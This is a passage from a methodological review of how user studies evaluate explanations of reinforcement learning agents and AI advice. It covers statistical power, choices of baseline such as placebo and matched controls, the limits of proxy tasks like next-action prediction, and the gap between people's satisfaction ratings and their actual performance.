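Only one of the seven could reliably detect a medium effect of 0.5, and none could reliably detect 0.3. The within-subject figures use the standard deviation of each person's change, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. These are examples, not a random sample of the field, but four of the six papers are from 2026, so small samples are not limited to early work.

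Convention may partly explain the small samples. In the wider explainable AI literature, according to Rong and colleagues, studies with separate groups usually have at least about 30 participants. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites Caine's finding that the median sample was 20 in papers at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Researchers who copy these numbers may satisfy reviewers but still have too few participants to detect the effects they are looking for.

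### When a small study is enough

A small study can reveal serious usability problems without a statistical test. Before their main experiment, Fernandes and Sardinha tried their system on eight graduate students. The first version produced an explanation at every time step, which the students found overwhelming and hard to follow. The researchers then limited explanations to moments when they might help coordination.

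Simple probability supports this use of small samples. If a fault affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Eight people have a 94 per cent chance of exposing a fault that affects three users in ten. Interviews can also help designers see why something went wrong and what to fix, which a satisfaction score alone would not. One of the eight strategy-game experts who tried *CausalXRL* was puzzled by a loop in its causal graph, in which two types of unit each seemed to reduce the other. With the experimenter's help, the expert recognised it as a trade-off between producing one type and the other.

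The scarcity of experts is another reasonable defence of small samples. Rong and colleagues describe studies with 14 medical professionals and with five radiologists, and cite a review of 73 sources on expertise, most of which had only five to ten experts. Five radiologists may tell a hospital more about a diagnostic tool than 500 online workers could. *CausalXRL* also argues that expertise matters more than sample size in a qualitative study.

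This defence is much weaker when researchers use a small sample to claim a measured benefit. The *CausalXRL* experts answered different multiple-choice questions with and without the new causal graphs, and got 8 out of 8 right with them and 4 out of 8 without. If each expert answered one question per condition, four did better with the graphs, four did equally well and none did worse. An exact test gives p = 0.125, because if the graphs made no difference, the four experts whose scores changed would all change in the same direction one time in eight. *CausalXRL* acknowledges in a footnote that the study wasn't designed for statistically powered comparisons, but its main text still presents the scores as reflecting a benefit. Asking each expert 20 questions per condition would have measured those eight people far more precisely without recruiting anyone else, although eight volunteers from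 a graduate student email list might still not represent other experts.

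## What should an explanation be compared with?

The effects Boggess and colleagues found are too large to be due to chance, but an effect size only measures the gap between two conditions. That gap may be wide because the new explanation was good or because the alternative was poor. To tell which, a reader has to check everything that differed between the groups.

Suppose researchers test written explanations of a delivery robot. The robot meets ten kinds of situation, such as a closed door or a pedestrian in its path, and the test has one two-choice question about each. Everyone watches four clips, each showing a different situation. In the explanation group, each clip also comes with a one-sentence explanation and a second clip to illustrate it, so these participants see eight situations. The sentences are useless. People know the answer for any situation they have seen and guess the rest.

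The control group then averages 4 + 6/2 = 7 correct answers, and the explanation group averages 8 + 2/2 = 9. With enough participants, this difference would be highly significant, and the researchers would probably credit the explanations for it. But a third group that watched all eight clips without the sentences would also average 9.

Real studies can have milder versions of this problem. In the StarCraft study by Madumal and colleagues, for example, people who got explanations could also ask the system questions, while the control group only watched the clips.

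### What each baseline can show

| Baseline | What a win over it shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Adding the whole package helped | Whether the content helped, or the extra material, time or attention |
| Placebo explanation | The content helped, beyond having something to read | Whether the explanation is better than nothing |
| Random or degraded explanation | The explanation is better than a wrong or damaged one | Whether it is any good |
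| Rival method | The explanation is better than that rival | Whether either method helps, and which difference between them matters |
| Control matched for information, reading time and presentation | The one remaining difference helped | How large the benefit of the whole package is |

Researchers disagree about using random explanations as baselines. Rong and colleagues recommend a baseline without explanations and, in studies that compare methods, a further baseline such as random explanations. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, consider random, misleading or false explanations generally unsuitable as baselines. They are right when a study measures performance, because a false explanation can make people perform worse than they would with no explanation, and a method could then beat the baseline without helping them. Random explanations are more useful when a study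 collects ratings, because if people rate them as highly as the real ones, they are not responding to the content.

A matched control is the most informative baseline for finding out why an explanation works. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example, although its participants were language models standing in for human readers. The models estimated the likely error in a forecast of a household's electricity use by choosing one of four ranges.

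| What the judges saw | Correct | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and its inputs | 35.8% | 3.33 |
| As above, plus the influence of each input and the forecaster's usual accuracy | 41.7% | 3.81 |
| As above, plus a written explanation of these figures | 39.2% | 3.92 |

Confidence rose by 0.48 points with the figures alone. The further rise with the explanation was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in accuracy. Someone who compared only the first and last rows would attribute the whole rise of 0.59 points to the explanation.

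Complete matching between the control and explanation groups is rarely possible, because a control group that receives all the information in an explanation has, in a sense, received the explanation. Researchers therefore have to decide which part they are testing, such as the facts, the wording or the choice of examples, and keep the rest the same for both groups.

### Useful explanations against placebos

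The idea of a placebo explanation goes back to a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, who found that people often accept an empty excuse for a small inconvenience. Shymanski and colleagues used placebo explanations in an experiment about US Social Security, the public pension system. Retired people can start claiming at any age from 62 to 70. Waiting increases the monthly payment but leaves fewer years to collect it. Participants saw details of invented people, including their expected lifespans, and tried to choose the claiming age that would bring each person the most money.

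The researchers recruited 189 people online and divided them into three groups of 63. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and, after each one, saw the best filing ages and how far off they had been. One group saw nothing more. Another also read a placebo explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The third read a useful explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. All three groups then did ten new scenarios without help and earned a bonus for accuracy.

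The average test error was 2.52 years with useful explanations, 2.87 with none and 3.05 with placebos.

| Comparison | Test error | Bonus pay |
|---|---|---|
| Useful explanation and placebo | p = 0.0025 | p = 0.0075 |
| Useful explanation and none | p = 0.073 | p = 0.036 |
| Placebo and none | p = 0.47 | p = 0.85 |

Useful explanations clearly beat placebos on both measures, but they beat giving no explanation only on bonus pay. Both measures come from the same answers, so the significant result on bonus pay is not independent evidence. Each year of error cost a quarter of the bonus, so an error of four years and an error of eight both earned nothing.

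Useful explanations most likely gave a modest benefit that the study could not establish on this measure. The reported statistics imply that the gap of 0.35 years was a little under 0.4 standard deviations, which is too small for groups of 63 to detect reliably, so the p-value of 0.073 does not show that the explanations failed to help.

Shymanski and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter. They concluded that placebos and no explanation produced equivalent test errors (p = 0.036). But their margin of half a year was wider than the 0.35-year advantage of useful explanations over none, so the test can't rule out a difference that matters in practice. The evidence for equivalence is stronger for bonus pay, where the margin was a tenth of the maximum (p = 0.001).

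In two of the three pairs that the researchers published, the placebo is longer than the useful explanation (33 words against 19, and 53 against 45). In the third, it is two words shorter. If these pairs are typical, length does not explain why the useful explanations did better.

People who read useful explanations were not significantly more satisfied with the practice section than people who read placebos (p = 0.45), and the two groups' satisfaction with the computer assistant was equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale (p = 0.048). These ratings alone would not have revealed the difference in performance. Shymanski and colleagues also predicted that placebos would satisfy people more than no explanation, but the results did not support this (p = 0.61).

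The experiment involved no reinforcement learning agent. The researchers wrote all the explanations, and the correct answers came from an online benefits calculator. The useful texts were accurate by design and taught rules that people could apply to the next scenario. An explanation generated from an agent's neural network may be wrong, or may describe a single decision without suggesting any rule. The experiment therefore shows that a placebo control can detect useful content, but not that explainable RL methods produce it.

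*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by the same team that had a similar result. Online workers practised chess puzzles involving forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one. After a wrong move, the program recommended the right one. A placebo explanation was only that this move was the most advantageous, while a useful explanation might be that it forked the king and rook.

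Scores depended on accuracy and speed, using the formula 1/√(moves × seconds). People averaged 0.129 on the test with useful explanations and 0.102 with placebos (p = 0.024). Two correct moves would earn the first score if made in 30 seconds and the second if made in 48. People without explanations averaged 0.110, which did not differ significantly from the score with useful explanations.

Most of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, which interrupted the two groups that received explanations but not the third. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that this annoyance hid the expected advantages over no explanation. It might account for the flat satisfaction ratings, but it accounts less well for the test scores, since explanations appeared only during practice. Even in practice, the placebo group outscored the group without explanations despite the interruptions (p = 0.024).

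The chess results are also less secure than the pension results. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes. They seem to have analysed the remaining 208 as if each came from a different person, although only 70 people made them.

The effect of a placebo explanation may depend on who people think wrote it. According to Shymanski and colleagues, Eiband and colleagues found that placebos increased trust in a healthy-eating app as much as real explanations did. But Bingjie Liu found that placebos increased trust only when people believed the explanation came from a human rather than a machine. Explainable RL researchers therefore can't assume that their participants would respond to a placebo as people did in other settings.

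### Random rationales in Frogger

In the arcade game Frogger, the player guides a frog across a busy road and a river. For *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) asked 60 people to play it and explain each move aloud. They used the more than 2,000 explanations they collected to train a neural network to produce a rationale, a sentence giving the sort of reason a human player might give. One version of the network received only the area around the frog, and the other received the whole board.

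The researchers then showed 128 people five videos of single moves. Each video came with three rationales: one from the network, one a player had given for a randomly chosen move, and one three researchers had unanimously picked as the best human rationale for the move shown. Participants rated each rationale on how much it inspired confidence, seemed human, justified the move and helped them understand it. The network's rationales scored significantly higher than the random ones on all four ratings and lower than the best human ones.

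Unlike the network's rationales, the random ones were about the wrong moment. One participant complained that they mentioned objects that were not in the scene. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is low and say that it establishes only that their rationales are not nonsensical. People even rated the network's sentences as more human than the random rationales, which came from humans, presumably because the network's sentences fitted the scene.

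The best human rationales are a more demanding standard, but participants rated them lower when they appeared beside rationales from the whole-board network than beside those from the narrower one. Participants were evidently comparing the three options with one another, so a random rationale on the same screen could have made the network's rationale look better than it would have alone.

In a second study, 65 people compared the network's two versions directly, and 48 had more confidence in the whole-board version and 15 in the other. The whole-board version's rationales were also more detailed, so people may have preferred the detail, not the wider view of the board.

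Human players made the moves in the videos, so there was no agent whose reasons the rationales could have matched. The two studies support the claim that people like generated reasons that fit what they see, but they don't show that such reasons help anyone understand an agent. The same caution applies to *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which reports that people liked a language model's explanations of search-and-rescue agents at least as much as a human expert's. Matching an expert is a much higher standard than beating a random sentence, but it still doesn't show that people learned from the explanations they liked.

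### Baselines that leave out the answer

If an explanation contains a fact needed for the test and the baseline omits it, participants who see the explanation will probably score higher. That shows the fact is useful, but participants might have learned it just as well in a simpler way.

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained extra models alongside an agent to record how strongly each source of reward affects each state. For a source c, such as a hazard, the model learns

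U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. This resembles the ordinary calculation of a Q-value, but it counts only rewards from source c and ignores whether they are positive or negative. When a user asks why the agent did not go another way, the program compares these influences along the two routes and puts the difference into words.

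In the experiment, 81 people predicted whether an agent on a grid would go up or down to reach a green square. Some coloured shapes carried a penalty, but participants did not know which. For the first prediction, the software assigned the penalty to a shape after each person had answered, so that everyone was wrong. Participants then saw the correct answer, with or without an explanation, and made two more predictions.

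| Group | People | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential explanation | 21 | 86% |
| Average Q-value of each route | 21 | 67% |
| Heatmap of the agent's expected reward | 19 | 63% |
| Correct answer only | 20 | 55% |

Only the difference between the first and last groups was significant. The experiential explanation described one route as passing through areas influenced by "dangerous blue obstacles", which was nearly everything a participant needed to know. The Q-values (for example, 9.85 for one route and 9.69 for the other) showed which route the agent preferred but not what it was avoiding. With the heatmap, people had to work out the hazard from a pattern of colours.

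The result supports the claim that novices predict better when they read which object is dangerous. It does not show that they need the extra models, because a control group that read "blue squares are dangerous" might have done equally well. The researchers had set the penalties themselves, so they could have written that sentence without any explanation method. The models would be more useful where nobody knows in advance which rewards influence a decision. Groups of about 20 are also too small to show whether the new explanations were better than those from the rival methods.

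Boggess and colleagues had a similar problem with their explanations of robot teams, in which some tasks have a fixed order and others can happen in either order. Their new explanations list both the tasks that will come next and those that may. No earlier method covered such teams, so for comparison the researchers adapted one designed for single agents, applied it to each robot separately and merged the results. The adapted explanations list only the tasks that are certain.

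One question asked participants to select all the tasks that could occur after a robot checked the stairs. The new explanation listed rescuing a victim and removing an obstacle as certain, and fighting a fire as possible. People could answer correctly by copying this list, but the older method gave them no such list. The effect for questions of this type was d = 2.69, which probably reflects the missing information more than how well people understood the robots. Gyevnar and Towers warn of the same problem with counterfactual explanations, which often contain the answer to the test question.

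The policy summaries in the other experiment differed in format as well. The new ones were a table of which robot does what and a list of rules about task order. The older ones were flowcharts, one for each robot, placed side by side, so people had to work out for themselves how the robots cooperated. Together, the two experiments support the conclusion that single-agent methods omit information about teamwork and that people can use this information when they get it. Putting the same facts into both formats would show whether the new layout also helps.

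### Matching the amount of behaviour

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used a better-controlled comparison. Participants judged what agents cared about, for example whether a driving agent put more weight on speed or on staying in the right-hand lane. Some saw a policy summary made up of the states where the choice of action mattered most, while others saw states picked at random from the agent's runs. Both kinds of summary showed eight states for the driving agents and five for Ms Pac-Man. The researchers made several random summaries for each game so that the result would not depend on a single random selection.

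They crossed this comparison with a second one by adding reward decomposition to two of the four conditions, as bar charts showing how much of each kind of reward the agent expected. After screening, 127 people remained in the driving experiment and 159 in the Ms Pac-Man experiment.

Among people who saw no bar charts, selecting important states improved judgments in Ms Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but made no significant difference in driving. Because the amount of footage was the same, the Ms Pac-Man result is good evidence that the choice of clips matters. This comparison comes closest of any in these four papers to changing one thing at a time.

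The comparison for reward decomposition is less well controlled. The bar charts improved judgments in both games, but people who received them saw still images instead of videos, because the charts take time to read. These people saw less of the agent's behaviour, so extra footage cannot explain the improvement. However, still images may be easier to study, and a group that saw them without charts would have tested this.

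The charts also came close to displaying the answers. If the bar for normal pills is the tallest in every image, a participant can conclude that the agent prefers pills without understanding how it plays. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. Their study supports using reward decomposition to show people an agent's priorities, but it does not establish whether the charts would help people with anything else, such as noticing when the agent is about to fail.

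### When no explanation is the right comparison

A company deciding whether to add explanations to a warehouse robot's control screen needs to compare that screen with and without them, since a screen with placebo explanations is not an option it would consider. Shymanski and colleagues argue that comparing an explanation with none is a flawed test of the explanation's quality, but the company needs to know the whole effect of adding it. If explanations help because they make operators look at the robot for longer, that benefit counts. So does any harm from distraction, which the messages may have caused in Fernandes and Sardinha's cooking game. Comparing the explanations with other text that takes as long to read would hide part of both effects.

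The pension experiment shows why a placebo group can't replace a group given no explanation. With only the placebo and useful-explanation groups, the study would have reported a clear advantage of 0.53 years. About a third of that gap exists because the placebo group did slightly worse than the group with no explanation. That difference may have been chance, but a two-group study would not have revealed it.

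Some users are also better off without explanations. Shymanski and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes the same detour around construction work every day. Its owner already trusts the decision, and reading the explanation again would waste time. A study can detect this only if it includes a condition without explanations.

This reply justifies adding an explanation but not a claim about why it works. In the delivery robot example, the company would be right to prefer the package with explanations to the original four clips. But it would do equally well by showing eight clips, without having to generate the sentences. To discover this, it needs both a group with no explanation and a matched control.

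Comparing an explanation with a matched control usually takes many more participants than comparing it with no explanation. If an explanation outperforms no explanation by d = 0.8 but half of that comes from extra viewing, its advantage over a matched control is 0.4, and detecting it takes about four times as many participants.

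## Do prediction tasks and satisfaction ratings show whether an explanation helps in use?

Prediction tasks and satisfaction ratings don't reliably show whether an explanation helps in use. An explanation can satisfy people, or help them predict what an agent will do, without helping them do anything else. People may also prefer one explanation in a prediction test and another when they have a decision to make.

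The clearest evidence comes from outside reinforcement learning. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested the same kinds of explanation in a proxy task and in a real decision. Its simulated AI was a decision-support system that advised a person on one case at a time. It had no policy and took no actions of its own.

### The same explanations in two tasks

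Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food. The question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The simulated AI answered correctly for three-quarters of the plates, and its answers came with one of two types of explanation. One type showed four similar plates whose fat content the AI had data on, and participants had to work out what the plates had in common. The other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Participants who received explanations saw each type with 12 plates.

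In the proxy version, the researchers told 183 people the true fat content and asked them what the AI would decide. In the other version, 65 different people saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation and then made their own decision.

| | Predicting the AI: similar plates | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Own decision: similar plates | Own decision: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
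| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct overall | 64% | 64% | about 74% | about 73% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred the version that showed similar plates, while people who made their own decisions trusted and preferred the version that listed ingredients. All four differences in these ratings were statistically significant or borderline, and Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments.

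Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to attention. Predicting the AI's answer requires studying the explanation, but a person making a decision can skim or ignore it. People in the prediction task reported that the ingredient lists took more mental effort. The team suspects that people making decisions avoided this effort by accepting the AI's advice, and perhaps thought an AI with demanding explanations was more competent. In a further study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which forced them to attend to the explanations. Eight preferred the similar plates, as the prediction group had, which fits this account, though the sample is small.

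The evidence that the proxy task was misleading about performance is weaker. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two types of explanation in either task, so a researcher who looked only at that figure would have reached the same conclusion from either one. (The table's overall figures for people's own decisions are calculated from their accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong.) The two types differed only when the AI gave bad advice, in which case people did better with similar plates (p = 0.01). Each person saw only three such errors per type, so the gap is about half a question.

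Even so, a main reason for keeping a person involved is to catch the AI's mistakes, and people preferred the explanations with which they caught fewer of them. People with explanations were right 74 per cent of the time on average, no better than the AI alone at 75 per cent. They outperformed the 19 people who saw recommendations without explanations and were right 68 per cent of the time. But the reported p-value of 0.02 seems to have been calculated as if the 2,016 answers from these 84 people were independent, so it is probably too small.

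The experiment tested only two types of explanation, so it shows that a proxy task can lead to the wrong conclusion, but not how often this happens.

### Fraud analysts and a more realistic repeat

A study that uses the real task and real users can still mislead if its details are unrealistic. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021) worked with three professional fraud analysts who reviewed online purchases for a retailer. The analysts first saw purchases with only their details, then purchases with a fraud score from a machine learning model, and finally purchases with the score and an explanation of it. The explanations came from three common methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, and listed the six details that had moved the score most.

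Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts in a more realistic setting. They used the actual fraud rate of 15 per cent, where the earlier study had made half of the purchases fraudulent, and let analysts pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as in their normal work. They also added explanations made of random or irrelevant details.

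| What analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds | 2022: accuracy | 2022: seconds | 2022: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Plus fraud score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| Plus explanation (range of three methods) | 56.5–59.7% | 43.0–50.3 | 80.9–83.2% | 57.7–67.3 | 9.7–11.6% |
| Plus random explanation | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
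| Plus irrelevant explanation | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the 2021 study, the fraud score seemed to make analysts less accurate, and the explanations seemed to restore at least half of the lost accuracy. In the 2022 study, the score made analysts more accurate, while the explanations slowed them down and brought no significant improvement. A retailer would have drawn opposite conclusions about the score from the two studies. The results for the explanations differ less than they seem to, because Jesus and colleagues report that the 2021 gain was not statistically significant, at least in comparison with the score alone, although Amarasinghe and colleagues describe it as significant.

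The last column of the table matters because the retailer cares about money, and accuracy is itself a proxy for that. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that missing a fraud cost the retailer three times the price of the purchase, while blocking an honest customer cost 0.8 times the price. Both mistakes lower accuracy equally. An analyst who approved every purchase would have caught no fraud but would have been 85 per cent accurate, better than any condition in the table.

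Analysts were completely sure of 24 per cent of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27 to 36 per cent with explanations. Analysts who are really more confident should pass fewer purchases to a senior colleague, but the share they passed on did not fall significantly. The added confidence seems to have appeared only in their questionnaire answers.

This repeat study doesn't isolate the cause of the different results, because Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once and the analysts had gained experience from the first study. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the comparisons. The study shows that a gain in accuracy under artificial conditions is poor evidence of a gain at work, but with three analysts and no equivalence test, it doesn't show that explanations have no effect on revenue.

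### Five tasks for testing explanations of an agent

The food and fraud studies concern single decisions, but with an agent, researchers have to choose which part of a long run of behaviour to ask about. Gyevnar and Towers describe two main uses of explanations: debugging, in which a developer checks an agent for faults before or after its release, and teaming, in which a person and an agent work together. The table lists their main objective tasks and what a good score on each may not show.

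| Task | What participants do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict the agent's next move or moves | The purpose of a long sequence of moves |
| Goal | Choose the agent's overall goal from a list | How the agent pursues the goal, and any goal not on the list |
| Sub-goal | Say what the agent will try to achieve over its next few moves | The overall goal; researchers must also decide what counts as a sub-goal |
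| Counterfactual | Find a change to the state that would alter the agent's action | Whether the person could work out the answer if the explanation did not supply it |
| Team performance | Complete a task with the agent | Whether the explanation had anything to do with the result |

They also suggest recording how long people take, which is easy but noisy, and how often teammates get in each other's way.

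The choice of task limits which explanations researchers can test. If participants have to predict an agent's next action, the explanation can't state that action, and if they have to identify its goal, the explanation can't name the goal. The next action and the goal may be the most useful things to tell a person working beside a robot.

None of the debugging tasks requires anyone to fix a fault. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark in which a language model receives a broken agent and one explanation method and tries to repair the agent. The method's score is the repaired agent's performance. The benchmark is still a plan, and a method that helps a language model may not help a human developer.

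Some researchers have asked people to find faults in agents. In one experiment that Rachum and colleagues describe, Olson and colleagues hid the position of the player's ship from a Space Invaders agent. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57 to 90 per cent after they saw counterfactual explanations. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compared a system that lets people search for particular behaviour with a fixed policy summary, and asked participants to find faults in highway-driving agents. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 70 people tried to identify what had caused an agent's failures. These tasks are simplified, but they resemble a developer's work more closely than guessing an agent's next move does.

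### Why predicting the next move is not enough

Suppose two agents have different goals but choose the same action in 90 per cent of the test states. A participant who thinks one agent has the other's goal, and reasons perfectly from that belief, will still predict 90 per cent of its actions correctly. In Ms Pac-Man, for example, an agent rewarded for eating dots and one rewarded only for surviving will both turn away from a nearby ghost. A test reveals the misunderstanding only if it includes states where the two agents would act differently.

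For example, one of the faults that Rachum and colleagues plan to put into their agents is a discount factor γ of 0.3 instead of 0.99. The agent moves around a grid with large treasures worth 10 points and small ones worth 1. Suppose it can collect only one treasure, and the large one is two steps further away than the small one. With γ = 0.3, the large treasure is worth 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 times as much as the small one, so the agent takes the small one. With γ = 0.99, the large treasure would be worth 10 × 0.99² ≈ 9.8 times as much.

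A participant could notice that the agent goes for the nearest treasure, predict nearly all of its moves, and never realise that anything is wrong. A developer needs to know that the agent undervalues distant rewards, and the prediction score doesn't measure whether the explanation reveals this.

Prediction errors also compound over a sequence of moves. If someone predicts each move with 95 per cent accuracy, and the errors are independent, the chance of predicting 40 moves in a row is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. Conversely, a participant may know an agent's exact goal and still mispredict its next move, because the agent plays badly or has several equally good options.

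Even for a single decision, correct predictions don't guarantee that a person has found the right reason. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, participants learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify graphs, with the relevant part of each graph highlighted. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

### Can people tell what a Ms Pac-Man agent wants?

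Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested understanding of long-term goals directly. They trained four Ms Pac-Man agents, each with a different reward:

- one point for each dot eaten
- one point for each energy pill or ghost eaten
- half a point for each time step survived
- minus half a point for each time step survived, so that the agent tries to lose a life quickly

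The researchers then recruited 100 people online. Each question showed a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and participants chose the agent's goal from the four options. Everyone answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, in random order, which gave 400 answers per method. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

The most successful method, Dataset Similarity Explanation, showed a video of what the agent had done from a similar position during training. TRD Summarisation used text and a chart to show the agent's expected rewards over the next 40 time steps. Optimal Action Description stated the next action in a sentence, and SARFA showed a saliency map for that action.

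| Explanation | Correct | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident | Ease of identifying the goal (1–5) | Felt understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

If all 400 answers were independent guesses, a method would usually score between 21 and 29 per cent. The next-action sentence and the saliency map both scored within that range.

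The forecast of expected rewards scored above chance, but about two thirds of its advantage came from one agent, which was trying to lose a life. People identified that agent 50.5 per cent of the time and the other three only about 30 per cent of the time. Only that agent had negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. A participant who noticed the sign and guessed among the other three goals would have scored 50 per cent overall. People scored only 34.9 per cent, so many of them evidently missed the sign.

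With the video, people identified every goal more often than they would have by guessing. They recognised the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69.3 per cent of the time, but the agent that ate dots only 40.5 per cent of the time. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the hunting one slightly more often than they identified it correctly.

Towers and colleagues also found that when people saw saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every agent. They suggest that people consistently misread which features mattered. However, if everyone had guessed, the most popular answer would still be wrong for every agent about one time in three. The scores also look like the result of guessing. If 100 people each guessed four answers, about 32 would get none right and 5 would get at least three right. With saliency maps, the numbers were 33 and 5.

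### How much the design could have affected these scores

The study had no condition without explanations, which Gyevnar and Towers recommend including. This matters less for accuracy, because the researchers paired each of 20 moments from the game with all four agents, so the picture alone carried no information about the goal. People who saw only the picture would have averaged 25 per cent whatever their preferences. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest a plain description of the next action as a baseline, and one of the four methods was such a description. The forecast of expected rewards beat it by about 6 percentage points, which falls just short of statistical significance if the answers were independent.

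A condition without explanations would have been more useful for the ratings. The study didn't measure how confident people felt with only a picture of the maze, so it can't show how much of the overconfidence came from the explanations.

The video raises a bigger problem, because it showed the agent's behaviour while the other methods only described or annotated it. The study did not compare it with an ordinary clip of the agent playing from the position in question, which a developer can watch without any explanation method. If people had done equally well with that clip, the search for a similar moment in the training data would have added nothing. The result still suggests that people learn more about an agent's goal from a short clip than from a saliency map or a statement of its next move.

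Four questions per method are too few to measure an individual reliably. Chance accounts for about three quarters of the variation in people's scores with the video. This hardly affects the averages over 400 answers, but it roughly halves any correlation between a person's score and another measure.

The researchers checked comprehension at the start but did not check attention later, and some participants may have rushed. Careless answers pull every score towards 25 per cent. If a fifth of all answers were random, attentive people would have scored about 60 per cent with the video and 22 per cent with the saliency map. Carelessness could therefore hide a modest benefit, but it can't easily explain why the same people did well with one method and no better than chance with another. Confusion is a more likely explanation for the results with the forecast of expected rewards, which requires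 some idea of what a reward is. Several participants said they had not understood the survey or the explanations.

The task itself can also be fairly criticized, because the saliency map and the next-action sentence explain a single move and may be useful for other purposes even if they don't help people identify goals. Puri and colleagues, for instance, tested the same saliency method on chess puzzles, where a single move matters. Developers usually know the goal they intended and want to find out whether the agent has learned a different one, but they have no list of four possibilities to choose from. Goal identification is closer to this problem than next-action prediction is, but it is still a proxy task.

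### When ratings follow performance and when they don't

Participants in the Ms Pac-Man study gave the video the highest average ratings for confidence, ease and understanding, and they also predicted most accurately with it. But the forecast of expected rewards got the lowest ratings on all three and came second in accuracy. Participants rated their understanding of the next-action sentence almost as high as that of the video (3.50 against 3.56), although their accuracy with it was close to chance.

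Towers and colleagues conclude that ratings are weak or even misleading evidence of effectiveness. The average ratings support this, but the lack of correlation between individual ratings and scores is less informative. When everyone is guessing, differences in scores are due to luck, which honest ratings can't reflect. With the video, which did convey something, accuracy rose from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones, although five "very unconfident" answers, four of them correct, don't fit this pattern. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* similarly reports that ratings correlated with prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

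This is a serious limitation because researchers collect ratings to find out whether an explanation is any good. If ratings track performance only when the explanation works, researchers can't use them to identify one that doesn't. With the saliency map, for example, people felt confident about nearly half of their answers, but only 24 per cent of those answers were correct.

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, found that preference and performance conflicted when the explanations had the same content. They described the policy of a simulated self-driving car in four formats: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified version of that text, and a short program. All four were complete and accurate. Each of the 231 online participants watched four short clips and predicted the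 car's next few actions, then answered the same questions again with an explanation in one of the formats.

People predicted best with the tree. Those who read the simplified text got an estimated 1.26 fewer of the four predictions right than those who saw the tree (p < 0.001), and those who read the original paragraph got 1.14 fewer (p < 0.01). Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree (p < 0.05) and the program (p < 0.001). The estimated gap in rated usefulness between the simplified text and the tree was 29.1 (standard error 12.5), on a transformed scale that doesn't convert directly into rating points. Trust did not differ significantly between the formats.

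The program is an even clearer case because people rated it the hardest to use, yet it improved their predictions more than the simplified text did, on a score that gave extra weight to confident answers (p < 0.05).

The tree's advantage over the simplified text depended on participants' experience with computer science. The advantage was 2.52 points on the same weighted score, which runs from −8 to 8, but the comparison shifted 2.16 points towards the text among people with little experience. If both estimates come from the same statistical model, which Tambwekar and Gombolay don't make clear, the tree's advantage almost disappears for these people. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience, so the trade-off between preference and performance may not apply to most novices.

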